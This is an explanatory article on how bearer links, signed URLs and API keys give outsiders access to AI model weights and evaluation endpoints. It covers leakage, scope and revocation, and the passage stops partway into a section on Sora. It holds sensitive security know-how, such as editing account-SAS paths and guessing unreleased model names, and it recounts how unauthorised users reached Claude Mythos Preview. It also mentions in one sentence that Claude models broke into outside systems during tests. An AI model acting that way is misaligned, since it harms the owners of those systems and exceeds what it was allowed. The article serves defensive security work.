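# Bearer links for sharing AI model weights and evaluation endpoints: leakage, revocation and audit

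## What is a bearer link, and who reaches AI models through one?

A bearer link is a web address that grants access to anyone who has it. The server sends the file or opens the service if the request contains the right string of characters, without checking who sent it. Password-reset emails contain bearer links, Google Calendar issues them as private addresses for calendars, and programmers on GitHub use them to share code they want kept out of search engines. AI developers use bearer links, and secret keys that work on the same principle, to let outsiders download a model or test one before its release.

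### Possession and identity

The usual alternative to a bearer link is a login. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, which Tennison edited for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, distinguishes two ways of controlling access. With a login, the server releases content only after the visitor supplies a password or a cookie that the browser kept from an earlier login. In the second method, the publisher puts the content at an address that nobody could guess and gives that address only to the people who should have it. The W3C calls such an address a capability URL, because anyone who has the URL has the capability to reach the content.

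Unlike a bearer link, a password belongs to an account, though it is also a secret that people lend. The operator can look up whose account made a request, ask for a second proof such as a code from a phone, and shut out one person without disturbing the others. When a request comes through a bearer link, the operator knows only that whoever sent it had the secret.

A bearer token has the same property. It is a secret string that a program sends with its request. The most familiar kind is the API key, which gives a program access to an application programming interface (API), the channel through which one piece of software sends requests to another. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for these tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. Cloud companies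 describe their own links similarly. According to Google Cloud's *Signed URLs*, anyone who has such a URL can use it while it is active, with or without an account. The equivalent page from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, equates the links with bearer tokens.

Meta's instructions for downloading its Llama models include both approaches. To get the files directly from Meta, a person fills in a form, accepts a licence and receives an email with a presigned URL, which expires after 24 hours or five downloads. To get them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, a person must sign in to an account and wait for somebody to review the request, which Meta estimates can take a few days. Hugging Face grants permission to that account, whereas anyone who is forwarded the emailed URL can use it until it expires.

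### What a copied link gives away

Bearer links and tokens differ in how much they reveal to a stranger who finds one in a forwarded email or a shared notebook. Here is an invented capability URL:

```
share.example.org/d/9fK2vQx7LmT4wZ8rB1nYc6Hs
```

The stranger can learn little from the address except the name of the service, because it contains no file name, owner or expiry date. The characters after the last slash are random, and the server looks them up in its own records to find the file. The stranger has to open the link to see where it leads, and doing so gives them access to the file.

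A signed URL is more talkative. It states its own permissions and expiry, and a cryptographic signature protects that statement against alteration. This invented one follows the pattern of Google Cloud's published example, with most of the signature cut:

```
storage.example.com/lab-weights/model-a/part-01.bin
  ?credential=release-bot@lab-project
  &date=20261005T090000Z
  &expires=900
  &signature=7c1e52...a94d
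```

Without opening the link, a reader can tell which storage area holds the file, that the file is one part of a model, which account created the link, and that the link worked for 900 seconds from nine o'clock on 5 October 2026. The reader can also guess that a second part exists, though changing "01" to "02" would break the signature. A signed URL can therefore reveal details of a developer's storage even after it no longer opens the file.

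An API key looks like this when a program sends it:

```
Authorization: Bearer ek-4tN8sVb2QpR7xJ5mLc3D
```

On its own, this key doesn't show which service accepts it or which models it opens, and it has no visible expiry date. The code around a key usually includes the service's address, and the key may then open everything its account is allowed to use, whereas a signed URL typically opens one file. A program can also put a token in the address itself, which makes the address a bearer link. Jones and Hardt advise against this unless no other method is possible, because servers are likely to log the address.

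None of these examples contains the name of its intended recipient. The signed URL does identify an account, but it is the issuer's.

### Files that stay and endpoints that close

Model weights are the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and an outsider may receive one of these instead of the finished version. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight if its developer has publicly released the weights for anyone to copy and redistribute freely, and closed-weight if people can reach it only through an API or something similar.

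An evaluation endpoint is a network address at which outsiders can query a model for testing or research. The model runs on the developer's computers, so testers receive its answers without receiving its weights.

This difference affects how much a developer can limit the harm after a leak. Suppose a link to weights and a key to an endpoint both reach the wrong person on a Monday, and the developer notices on Wednesday and cancels both. The key no longer works, so the harm is limited to whatever the intruder asked the model in those two days. Cancelling the link prevents further downloads, but an intruder who downloaded the weights on Tuesday can still use that copy without access to the developer's server, and can pass it on.

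Closing an endpoint does not take back the answers a tester has saved, and some endpoints return more than answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite earlier research in which outsiders worked out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it returned with its text. They warn that a tester with deeper access might recover some of the internal parameters or even the weights. An endpoint is still much safer to share by link than the weights, because extracting this information takes skill and many queries, whereas anyone who downloads the weights has all of them as soon as the transfer ends.

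### Who receives access

An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model. Some are specialist organisations, such as METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Others are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave the institute non-public prototypes of its safeguards, along with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to answer any request, even a harmful one.

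OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's outside assessors by the work they do. Independent laboratories run their own tests on early checkpoints. Experts in subjects such as biology try realistic tasks with the model and score how much it helped. Methodology reviewers may not need to use the model. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it sent reviewers the records and methods of its own experiments, because repeating them would have required infrastructure that few outsiders have.

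Academic and independent researchers apply for access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invites safety and security researchers to apply to try models before release. Contractors are another group. In *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, one developer mentions paying private consultants for some evaluations. Ordinary customers can also try a product before its launch, usually with all its safeguards switched on.

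OpenAI requires its third-party assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and offers all of them compensation, sometimes as API credit. It therefore knows who it has contracts with, but its servers cannot use a bearer token alone to check that the same people are sending the requests.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much access a tester has matters as much as who the tester is. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels and assign a different security risk to each.

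| Level | What the evaluator can do | Main security concern |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model and read its outputs. This can include checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning, and the option of switching safety filters off | Low for the model itself, since the evaluator sees no internals |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the scores that the model gives to each possible next word fragment; change how it picks among them; train it further on the evaluator's own data | The scores can reveal the model's size and architecture |
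| White-box | View and change the model's internal states in full; see the gradients, the signals that guide training; train it towards a goal of the evaluator's own choosing; inspect the safety filters directly | The evaluator may be able to reconstruct parameters |

Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, a developer can give white-box access without handing over the weights. It can offer white-box tools through an API while the parameters remain on its own servers, or it can bring the evaluators on site. The developer can therefore decide how deep the access goes separately from who holds the weights.

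"Black-box" also covers a wide range of access. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the highest level of access they had granted before release. The possible answers ranged from a standard API with the normal user filters, to the same API with the filters disabled, to a helpful-only or untuned model, to a fine-tuning interface without safety checks. Under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, every level before fine-tuning is black-box. Yet someone who steals a key to the standard API gets roughly what a paying customer will have after launch, whereas a key to a helpful-only model gives them a model that does not refuse.

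Other writers define these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues count seeing the model's written reasoning as grey-box access, and their white-box access includes full visibility of the weights and training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and tool records that a company holds when it deploys another firm's model. An agreement for "grey-box access" that doesn't list what the evaluator will receive could mean any of these. For testing before release, Charnock and colleagues' version is the most practical because it defines access by what an evaluator can do.

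By their account, most outside testing of closed models is done with limited access, often black-box only, and as of January 2026 no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. So outside testers of closed models hold a key to an endpoint far more often than a link to a file. Links to files matter most where a developer distributes weights under a licence, as Meta does, or shares them with selected partners.

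### Why anyone would choose a link

A team of four university researchers might need a model for two weeks, which is a realistic length of time. METR spent two weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. Some evaluators have had a week or less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

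Tennison gives several reasons why websites use capability URLs, and three of them bear on this team. (Her remaining reason concerns websites that keep content from untrusted users on separate domains, and has little to do with model access.)

A bearer link requires no login. Creating an account is a burden for people who will use a service only briefly, and running an account system takes work and requires the operator to store personal data. With a link, the team can start on the first morning. A registration that took three days would use up nearly a third of their ten working days. However, a developer that wants to vet the researchers or have them sign an agreement still has to do so before it sends anything.

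Bearer links make it easy to delegate access. Tennison's example is a meeting between several organisations, where the organiser does not know everyone who should attend. The organiser sends the URL to one representative in each organisation, who passes it to the right colleagues. In the research team, the leader might find on the fourth day that the analysis needs a statistician from another department. She can forward the link, and the statistician can start work within minutes. The developer is not told, which may be convenient or a problem depending on what the link opens. Tennison suggests that the owner of a resource make separate URLs for different people or groups, and for different actions such as viewing and editing, so that the owner can withdraw one without withdrawing the rest. Giving each of the four researchers a separate link would keep most of the convenience.

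Bearer links simplify the client, the program that sends the requests. Tennison describes programs that log in once, receive a list of capability URLs, and use those for the rest of the session without authenticating again. In the virtual world Second Life, for example, a program submitted a username and password on one form and got back a separate URL for each thing it was allowed to do. Tennison argues that this saves bandwidth and processing when a program sends many small messages. For a language model, the saving is probably trivial next to the computation needed to generate an answer. The team does gain a shorter script. A computer in a university cluster, with no browser and nobody sitting at it, can fetch a weight file from a signed URL with a single command, and it can send ten thousand test questions to an endpoint with one API key in a settings file.

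The second and third of these advantages exist because the secret works for any person and on any machine, which is also why a leaked link is dangerous. People disagree about whether that is acceptable for a model, and for how long. Tennison herself concludes that capability URLs will not be secure enough for some applications.

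## How does a link carry the right to download model weights?

A server that receives a bearer link has to determine which file the link covers, whether the holder may only read that file or also replace it, and whether the permission has expired. Some web services keep this information in their own records and put only a random string in the link. Others write the information into the link itself and add a signature so that the server can detect any changes.

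Suppose a developer wants to share a 400 GB checkpoint with three outside teams. The developer has split it into 100 files of 4 GB, named `part-00.bin` to `part-99.bin`, in a folder called `model-a`.

### A random string and a lookup

To share one of these files in the first way, the developer's server generates a long random string and adds a line to a table:

```
string                     file                  may    until
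9fK2vQx7LmT4wZ8rB1nYc6Hs   model-a/part-01.bin   read   9 October, 18:00
```

The server puts the string into a web address, and the developer sends that address to a team. When a request comes in, the server looks up the string in the table and sends the file if the string is there and the expiry time in the last column has not passed. For an expired link, Tennison recommends one of two standard replies, "Not Found" or "Gone". "Gone" takes more work because the server must keep a record of its old strings, but that record also prevents it from reusing one for a new file.

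After sending a link, the developer can change its line in the table, for instance to make the link expire sooner, without changing the address. But every server that delivers the files needs access to the table. A thief who copies the table gets every working link in it, unless the developer stores only scrambled versions of the strings, as websites do with passwords.

A string can also give access to a whole folder. Tennison describes Tahoe-LAFS, an open cloud storage system in which a secret string identifies a directory and is followed by the path to a file. With the string for `model-a`, a team could reach all 100 files by adding their names. Tahoe-LAFS issues separate strings for read-write access, read-only access and verification.

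### How long guessing would take

This design fails if an outsider can guess a valid string. Tennison's example of a guessable address ends in a number that goes up by one with each new link, so anyone can find other links by trying the numbers in turn. She recommends a value from a secure random number generator with at least 120 bits of randomness. Each bit doubles the number of possible strings, so *n* bits give 2ⁿ of them.

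An attacker who tries strings at random doesn't need to find a particular link, because any valid one will do. The average time to the first hit is therefore:

```
time = 2ⁿ / (number of valid links × guesses per second)
```

If a service has 1,000 valid links of only 40 bits each, roughly one in 1.1 billion of the about 1.1 trillion possible strings is valid. An attacker who makes 1,000 guesses a second needs about 1.1 million seconds on average, or a little under 13 days, to find a valid link, and has about a 1 in 13 chance of finding one on the first day.

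| Random bits | Possible strings | Average time to first hit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12.7 days |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 4.2 × 10²² years |

The last figure is about three trillion times the age of the universe. With 64 bits, the time is more than half a million years, but an attacker making a million guesses a second would cut that to 585 years. If the service also had a million links instead of 1,000, it would fall to seven months. Going from 64 to 120 bits makes the string only 10 characters longer. If it uses capital letters, small letters and digits, each character adds almost six bits, so 64 bits take 11 characters and 120 bits take 21.

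The 24-character string in the table above has about 143 bits if every character is random. Tennison also accepts a version 4 UUID, a standard identifier with 122 random bits. She warns against using a URL shortener whose addresses are easier to guess than the original link. A seven-character short address has at most about 42 bits, and an attacker who guesses it reaches the same file without the long string. With 120 bits and no shortener, an attacker is far more likely to succeed by looking for a copy of the link than by guessing it.

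### A signed statement

In the second design, the server doesn't need to store a record for each link. The issuer writes a short statement of the resource, the permission and the expiry, and computes a signature from that statement and a secret key. The link contains the statement and the signature but not the key. When a request arrives, the server recomputes the signature from the statement in the link and the same key. If the result matches the signature in the link, someone with the key signed exactly this statement. The server then checks that the link has not expired and sends the file.

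Most of the links in this section use a method that Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, set out for checking messages with a shared secret. It builds on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. With SHA-256, the function that Amazon and Microsoft use here, the output is 256 bits long, and changing one character of the input produces an unrelated output. A plain hash of the statement would not protect it, because anyone could write in a later expiry and compute a new hash. HMAC adds the key:

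```
HMAC(K, text) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ text ) )
```

Here H is the hash function, K is the secret key and *text* is the statement. The symbol ‖ joins two strings end to end. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The names *ipad* and *opad* stand for two fixed strings, the byte 36 and the byte 5C (in hexadecimal), each repeated until it fills one 64-byte block. The computation goes as follows:

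1. Add zeros to the end of the key until it is 64 bytes long.
2. Combine the padded key with *ipad*, put the statement after the result, and hash the whole.
3. Combine the padded key with *opad*, put the hash from step 2 after the result, and hash again. The output is the signature.

The second hash stops someone with one valid signature from computing a valid signature for a longer statement that begins with the same text. They could do this if the issuer put the key in front of the statement and hashed only once with SHA-256.

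A full 256-bit signature is even harder to guess than a 120-bit string. Some systems shorten the signature. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend keeping at least half of the hash output, and never fewer than 80 bits.

The signing key is a better target than a link, because a thief who has the key can write new statements for any file within its reach, while a stolen link opens only what its one statement covers. Anyone who has a signed link can also try to guess the key. The link contains a statement and its correct signature, so they can test guesses on their own computers, with no server to slow them down. Krawczyk and colleagues advise choosing the key at random, making it at least as long as the hash output (32 bytes for SHA-256) and replacing it periodically. A memorable phrase would be a poor key because it is easier to guess than a random one.

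### An Amazon S3 link, part by part

S3 is Amazon's file storage service. AWS's *Authenticating Requests* gives a complete worked example, in which the owner of a file called `test.txt` shares it for 24 hours. A link of the same form to the developer's `part-01.bin`, with invented values, line breaks added and most of the signature cut, looks like this:

```
lab-weights.s3.amazonaws.com/model-a/part-01.bin
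  ?X-Amz-Algorithm=AWS4-HMAC-SHA256
  &X-Amz-Credential=AKIAEXAMPLELAB01/20261008/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request
  &X-Amz-Date=20261008T180000Z
  &X-Amz-Expires=86400
  &X-Amz-SignedHeaders=host
  &X-Amz-Signature=b71f04ce...93d8a25e
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `lab-weights` and `/model-a/part-01.bin` | The bucket, which is Amazon's name for a storage area, and the file in it |
| `X-Amz-Algorithm` | The signing method: HMAC with SHA-256 |
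| `X-Amz-Credential` | The public identifier of the issuer's access key, then the date, region and service for which the signature is valid |
| `X-Amz-Date` | The time of signing: 18:00 on 8 October 2026, in universal time |
| `X-Amz-Expires` | The link's lifetime in seconds; 86,400 seconds is 24 hours |
| `X-Amz-SignedHeaders` | The request headers that the signature covers. These must include `host`, the name of the server |
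| `X-Amz-Signature` | The output of the HMAC, as 64 hexadecimal digits |

If the issuer signs with temporary credentials, the link also contains a session token under the name `X-Amz-Security-Token`.

The issuer's software computes the signature in stages. It first writes out the request that the recipient will send, in a fixed layout: the method (`GET`, for a download), the path to the file, all the parameters except the signature in alphabetical order, and the signed headers. At the end comes the phrase `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD`, where other kinds of request would have a hash of the data they send. The software hashes this text and puts the hash into a four-line statement:

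```
AWS4-HMAC-SHA256
20261008T180000Z
20261008/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request
5e90c1d7...28ab63f4
```

The software does not sign this statement with the issuer's secret key directly. It derives a narrower key first, by running HMAC four times:

```
date key     = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, "20261008")
region key   = HMAC(date key, "us-east-1")
service key  = HMAC(region key, "s3")
signing key  = HMAC(service key, "aws4_request")
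signature    = HMAC(signing key, four-line statement)
```

Someone who stole only the signing key could forge S3 links for that date and region, but could not recover the secret key from it and use that to access Amazon's other services.

When the recipient opens the link, Amazon recalculates the signature and compares it with the one in the link, according to AWS's general guide to signing. The fixed layout matters because both sides must hash exactly the same characters. Common causes of a mismatch, according to AWS, include company proxies that alter headers or parameters and computer clocks that have drifted.

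The hashed text includes both the path and the method, so changing the file name breaks the signature, and nobody can use a download link to upload a file. However, the parameters don't show which method the issuer signed, so someone who finds a link with only these parameters can't tell whether it fetches or replaces a file.

The signature on a download link covers the file's name but not its contents. If the developer corrects a fault in `part-01.bin` on Tuesday and saves the file under the same name, a link issued on Monday will fetch the corrected version. The team using the link might welcome the correction, or might test two slightly different models without noticing.

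AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs* adds that a link can allow only what its signer may do, and that Amazon checks the signer's permissions when the request arrives. An employee who has no right to read the `model-a` folder can still produce a link to it that looks correct, but the link will not work. According to the same guide, the signature is the only inherently secret part of the link. Someone posting a faulty link in a public help forum should therefore remove the signature. Removing only the bucket name is poor protection, since others may know or guess it.

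The issuer computes the signature with its own key, so Amazon need not know a link exists until somebody uses it. Anyone with valid credentials can create a link. Nobody has a list of the links in circulation unless the developer records each one when signing it.

### Azure's three kinds of signed link

Signed links in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, are called shared access signatures (SAS). An Azure customer's storage account holds containers, which hold files that Microsoft calls blobs. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* describes three kinds of SAS. They look alike to a recipient but differ a good deal in which key signs them and how much they can give access to.

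| Kind | Key that signs it | How far it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | The storage account key | Several storage services at once, across all the containers and files in the account |
| Service SAS | The storage account key | One storage service; for blobs, a container or a single file |
| User delegation SAS | A temporary key that the issuer gets by signing in | For blobs, a container, a folder or a single file, within the issuer's own permissions |

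The account SAS has the widest scope. According to Microsoft's *Create an account SAS*, the text that the issuer signs includes the account name, permissions, services, resource types, start and end times, and any limits on network address and protocol, but no container or file name. A recipient can therefore edit the path in the link without invalidating the signature, which is impossible with an S3 link. If the developer sent a team an account SAS with a path ending in `model-a/part-01.bin`, the team could change `model-a` to `model-b` and download a different model. If the SAS also allowed listing, the team could look up the name instead of guessing it.

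An issuer cannot restrict an account SAS to a folder, but can restrict it in other ways, such as by allowing reading but not writing. Microsoft accidentally exposed its own internal data through an account SAS in 2023.

A service SAS can be limited to one file, but the program that creates it must have the account key or permission to fetch it, according to Microsoft's *Create a service SAS for a blob with .NET*. The same key can sign an account SAS, so someone who broke into a script that issues single-file links could gain access to the entire account.

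The issuer of a user delegation SAS signs links with a user delegation key, so it never handles the account key. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the issuer signs in through Entra, Microsoft's identity system, and requests this key from Azure. It can then sign any number of links until the key expires. A recipient gets only the permissions that are both listed in the link and granted to the issuer. If the developer's sharing program has read-only access to `model-a` but a bug makes it issue read-write links, recipients can still only read.

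Microsoft recommends the user delegation SAS over the other two kinds, and there seems to be little reason to choose either of those for model weights. User delegation used to work only for blobs, but *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* (ellievail, 2026) announced its extension to Azure's other storage services. *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) announced a preview of a variant that works only for one named user and so is no longer a pure bearer link.

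### One folder link or a hundred file links

The developer with the 400 GB checkpoint now has a choice to make about scope, meaning which files a link opens and what the holder may do with them. An S3 presigned URL names a single file, so each team needs 100 links, and three teams need 300. On Azure, one link per team can be enough. despindola (2026), in *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*, writes that Azure's links to blobs had historically covered either a whole container or one file, and that a single link can now cover everything under a chosen folder. Here is an invented example, without the fields that describe the signing key:

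```
labstore.blob.core.windows.net/checkpoints/model-a/part-01.bin
  ?sr=d
  &sdd=1
  &sp=rl
  &se=2026-10-09T18:00:00Z
  &spr=https
  &sig=Vb3k...9w%3D
```

The code `sr=d` means the link covers a directory, and `sdd=1` means the directory is one level below the container `checkpoints`. The letters `rl` allow reading and listing, `se` gives the expiry, and `spr=https` rules out unencrypted connections. To download any other file in `model-a`, the team can replace `part-01.bin` with that file's name and keep everything after the question mark.

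Sharing the 400 GB checkpoint as 100 separate links, instead of one folder link, limits the damage from a leak only if the links leak one at a time. For example, a researcher could paste the link to a single failed download, such as `part-01.bin`, into a help forum. A stranger who found it would get 4 GB, or 1 per cent of the checkpoint, which is not enough to run the model. More often, though, the developer will probably send a team all 100 links in one text file, and anyone who gets that file can download the whole model, as they could with the folder link.

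File links are also safer because a folder link gives access to files that the developer adds later. If an engineer saves a more capable version of the model into `model-a` the following week, all three teams can download it while their links still work, though nobody decided to share it. The developer can avoid this by copying the 100 files into a new folder and adding nothing else to it.

Granting write permission would be a mistake with either kind of link. If a folder link allowed writing, one team, or a stranger with its link, could replace `part-37.bin` with an altered file, and the other two teams would download an altered model. Granting list permission is less serious, but it lets anyone with the link see the names of everything in the folder.

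File size also matters because a download can take longer than its link lasts. AWS explains that S3 checks the expiry only when a request begins, so a download that has started will continue past the deadline, but the recipient cannot resume it if the connection drops after that. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, 400 GB takes almost nine hours, and a 4 GB file takes a little over five minutes. If a team's links all last one hour and it fetches the files one after another, it will have started only 12 of the 100 by the deadline. The developer can issue links that last a day or have a program sign each link when the team is ready for that file.

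Tennison advises giving each group its own URL. Random strings do this automatically, since the server generates a new string every time. A signature has no randomness, so if the developer signs a link to `part-01.bin` for two teams in the same second, with the same key and lifetime, both teams get the same link and nothing in it distinguishes them. Signing with a different access key for each team avoids this.

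### Meta's emailed links and Hugging Face's gated models

Meta and Hugging Face both check the person and use a link that works for anyone who has it, but they check at different points. For Llama models, Meta checks the person once, before emailing a presigned URL limited to 24 hours and five downloads.

A signed statement can include the 24-hour limit, which is the same 86,400 seconds as in Amazon's example. It cannot enforce the limit of five downloads, because using a link does not invalidate its signature. AWS confirms that people can use a presigned URL repeatedly until it expires. To enforce the download limit, a server has to keep count. An emailed Llama link therefore combines the two designs, relying on both its signature and a record kept by Meta.

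Hugging Face calls a model gated if people need permission to download it, and it grants that permission to an account. To download a file, a program sends the account's access token. If the account has permission, Hugging Face returns a short-lived signed link, which the program follows to the storage server. The person may never see this link. It can expire quickly because nobody has to email it and wait for the recipient to open it.

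According to AWS, the general reason for building a service this way is that Amazon's storage accepts only Amazon credentials, while a website like this one has its own accounts. The website could fetch each file and pass it to the user, but then its servers would have to transfer all the data, which would be 1.2 terabytes for the three teams and their 400 GB checkpoint. With presigned links, the website checks the account and sends an address a few hundred characters long, and the storage service delivers the file.

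The second arrangement is safer for weights that a developer wants to restrict, because a copied download link soon stops working and each new link requires an account check. But the access token is still a bearer token, so a researcher who leaves one in a shared notebook lets the notebook's readers request new download links in the researcher's name.

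## How do outsiders get into an unreleased model, and how has that access spread?

A developer that opens an evaluation endpoint has to give its testers a way to find the model and, usually, a credential, which is a key or login that the server will accept. The four common arrangements differ in how easily someone other than the intended tester can get in.

| Way in | What the server checks | What a second person needs |
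|---|---|---|
| API key and model name | That the key is valid and, if the developer has set this up, that its account may use that model | A working key and the model's name |
| Secret address | That the address exists | The address |
| Shared workspace at a contractor | The contractor checks the worker's login; the developer checks the contractor's key | A worker's login, or a worker willing to help |
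| Temporary public link to a demo or notebook | The developer checks the key that the tester put behind the page | The link, while the page is running |

### Four ways in

Developers usually offer many models at one web address, and the program that sends a request names the one it wants. This is an invented request to a model called `heron-4-preview`:

```
POST api.example-lab.com/v1/generate
Authorization: Bearer ek-4tN8sVb2QpR7xJ5mLc3D

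{ "model": "heron-4-preview",
  "prompt": "Find the error in this program." }
```

A well-designed server finds the account that the key belongs to, then checks whether that account may use `heron-4-preview`. A developer can easily forget the second check because omitting it doesn't affect honest users, who request only the models they know about. Without it, a tester who received a key for `heron-3-preview` can reach the new model by changing one digit in the model name.

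The server's error messages can also reveal which unreleased models exist. If it replies "no permission" when a key's account may not use a model, and "not found" when the model does not exist, anyone with a valid key can test guessed names. Giving the same reply in both cases prevents this.

The developer can put the model on its own web page or server and send testers the secret address. If there is no login or key, the address is a bearer link and should contain a long random string, but engineers like readable addresses. If last year's model was at `heron-3.preview.example-lab.com`, a former tester can guess the address of this year's model.

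Contractors that test or help train models often have their staff sign in to a shared website, which the contractor runs and which sends the workers' questions to the developer with the contractor's key. Thirty workers may use one key, and their requests then reach the developer's server as if from a single customer. Whether a stranger can get in depends mostly on how well the contractor protects its logins. Hiding a model from the website's menu does not block access if the key still works for that model.

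Testers create the last kind of access. A researcher who wants to show a model to a colleague can write a small web page with a text box, run it on a hosting site or a laptop, and share the link. The page adds the researcher's key to each visitor's question. Visitors never see the key, so they lose access as soon as the researcher takes the page down. A shared notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, is worse if the researcher has typed the key into the code, because every reader can copy the key and use it from anywhere until the developer cancels it.

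### Finding a model and having permission to use it

Knowing where a model is should not be enough to use it. A bank's web address is public, and the bank relies on the login. Of the four arrangements, only the secret address and the public demo link let anyone who knows the location use the model. The other two require both the unreleased model's name and a credential.

The name is a weak second barrier, though. Suppose a developer's model names consist of a family, a version number and a date, and an outsider can narrow them down to three families, two versions and 60 dates. Someone who tries one name every ten seconds will get through all 360 in an hour, whereas guessing a long random string would take impossibly long. Names also have to appear in instructions, invoices and the testers' code, so a developer cannot expect to keep one secret for long.

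Revealing a model's name does little harm if the developer's server checks permission for each model. Otherwise, anyone with any valid credential can reach the model by guessing its name, which seems close to what happened at Anthropic in 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems first. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations.

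Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The forum was a Discord channel whose members collected information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest account of how the group got in. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had credentials for that work. The group worked out where the model was by combining these with details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026)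 adds that the leaked details concerned Anthropic's past practices. The group apparently assumed that Anthropic would follow the same pattern.

According to the published account, the group needed both the contractor's access and a correct guess at the model's location to reach Mythos. Nobody is reported to have posted a link that opened it for anyone who clicked.

Much of the story depends on one person, whom Bloomberg did not name because the person feared reprisal.

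| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The group got in on 7 April and used the model regularly afterwards | The unnamed person, and documents that Bloomberg saw |
| The group was able to use Mythos | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| The group used a contractor's credentials and a guessed location | Bloomberg's reporting; Anthropic has not confirmed the method |
| The group avoided cyberattacks | The unnamed person |
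| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The unnamed person |
| Somebody may have reached Mythos through a contractor's systems | Anthropic, which said that it was investigating |

The live demonstration is the strongest evidence. It shows that the group could use the model when it met the reporters, but it doesn't show when the group first got access. The claim about other unreleased models is the most worrying and has the least evidence to support it. If it is true, the contractor's credentials probably gave access to a range of models, and the failure was much larger than one lucky guess.

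The group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. SiliconANGLE writes that the group reportedly chose such tasks to avoid detection.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. It confirmed the inquiry the day after Bloomberg's report, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the group still had access when Bloomberg published, and the trade site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had since cut the group off.

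Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since then. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), responds to a different problem, in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. So the public still has no official account of how the forum members got access to Mythos, how long they had it or what they asked the model.

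The largest gap in the reports is whether Anthropic had authorised the contractor to test Mythos. If it had, the server correctly accepted the credentials, and the problem was that an employee let friends use them. If the contractor had permission only for other models, a server accepted a valid credential for a model that the credential did not cover. An authorised tester would presumably have been told where the model was and would not have needed to guess, so the reports point towards the second possibility, but they do not settle it.

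They also do not show exactly what the group guessed. The Next Web calls it a URL, while eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* refers more loosely to where the model was hosted. It could have been a web address or a model name in a request like the one to `heron-4-preview`.

This uncertainty matters for judging who was at fault. The Next Web argues that the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls and the contractor's, and calls the episode a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. That may be right, but if the contractor's key went straight to Anthropic's servers, only Anthropic could have checked which models it was allowed to open.

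David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. His estimate is plausible, since 50 organisations with 40 users each would make 2,000 people. By late May, access had spread to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which cites the news site CyberScoop. But Lindner's argument doesn't quite fit this case, because the person in the reports worked for a contractor that evaluated models. A shorter list of Glasswing partners might have made no difference.

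### Sora, November 2024

In the earlier case, outsiders got in through invited testers rather than by guessing. In 2024 OpenAI invited several hundred artists to try Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, before its release. On 26 November some of them gave the public a way to use it, to protest how the company treated its testers.

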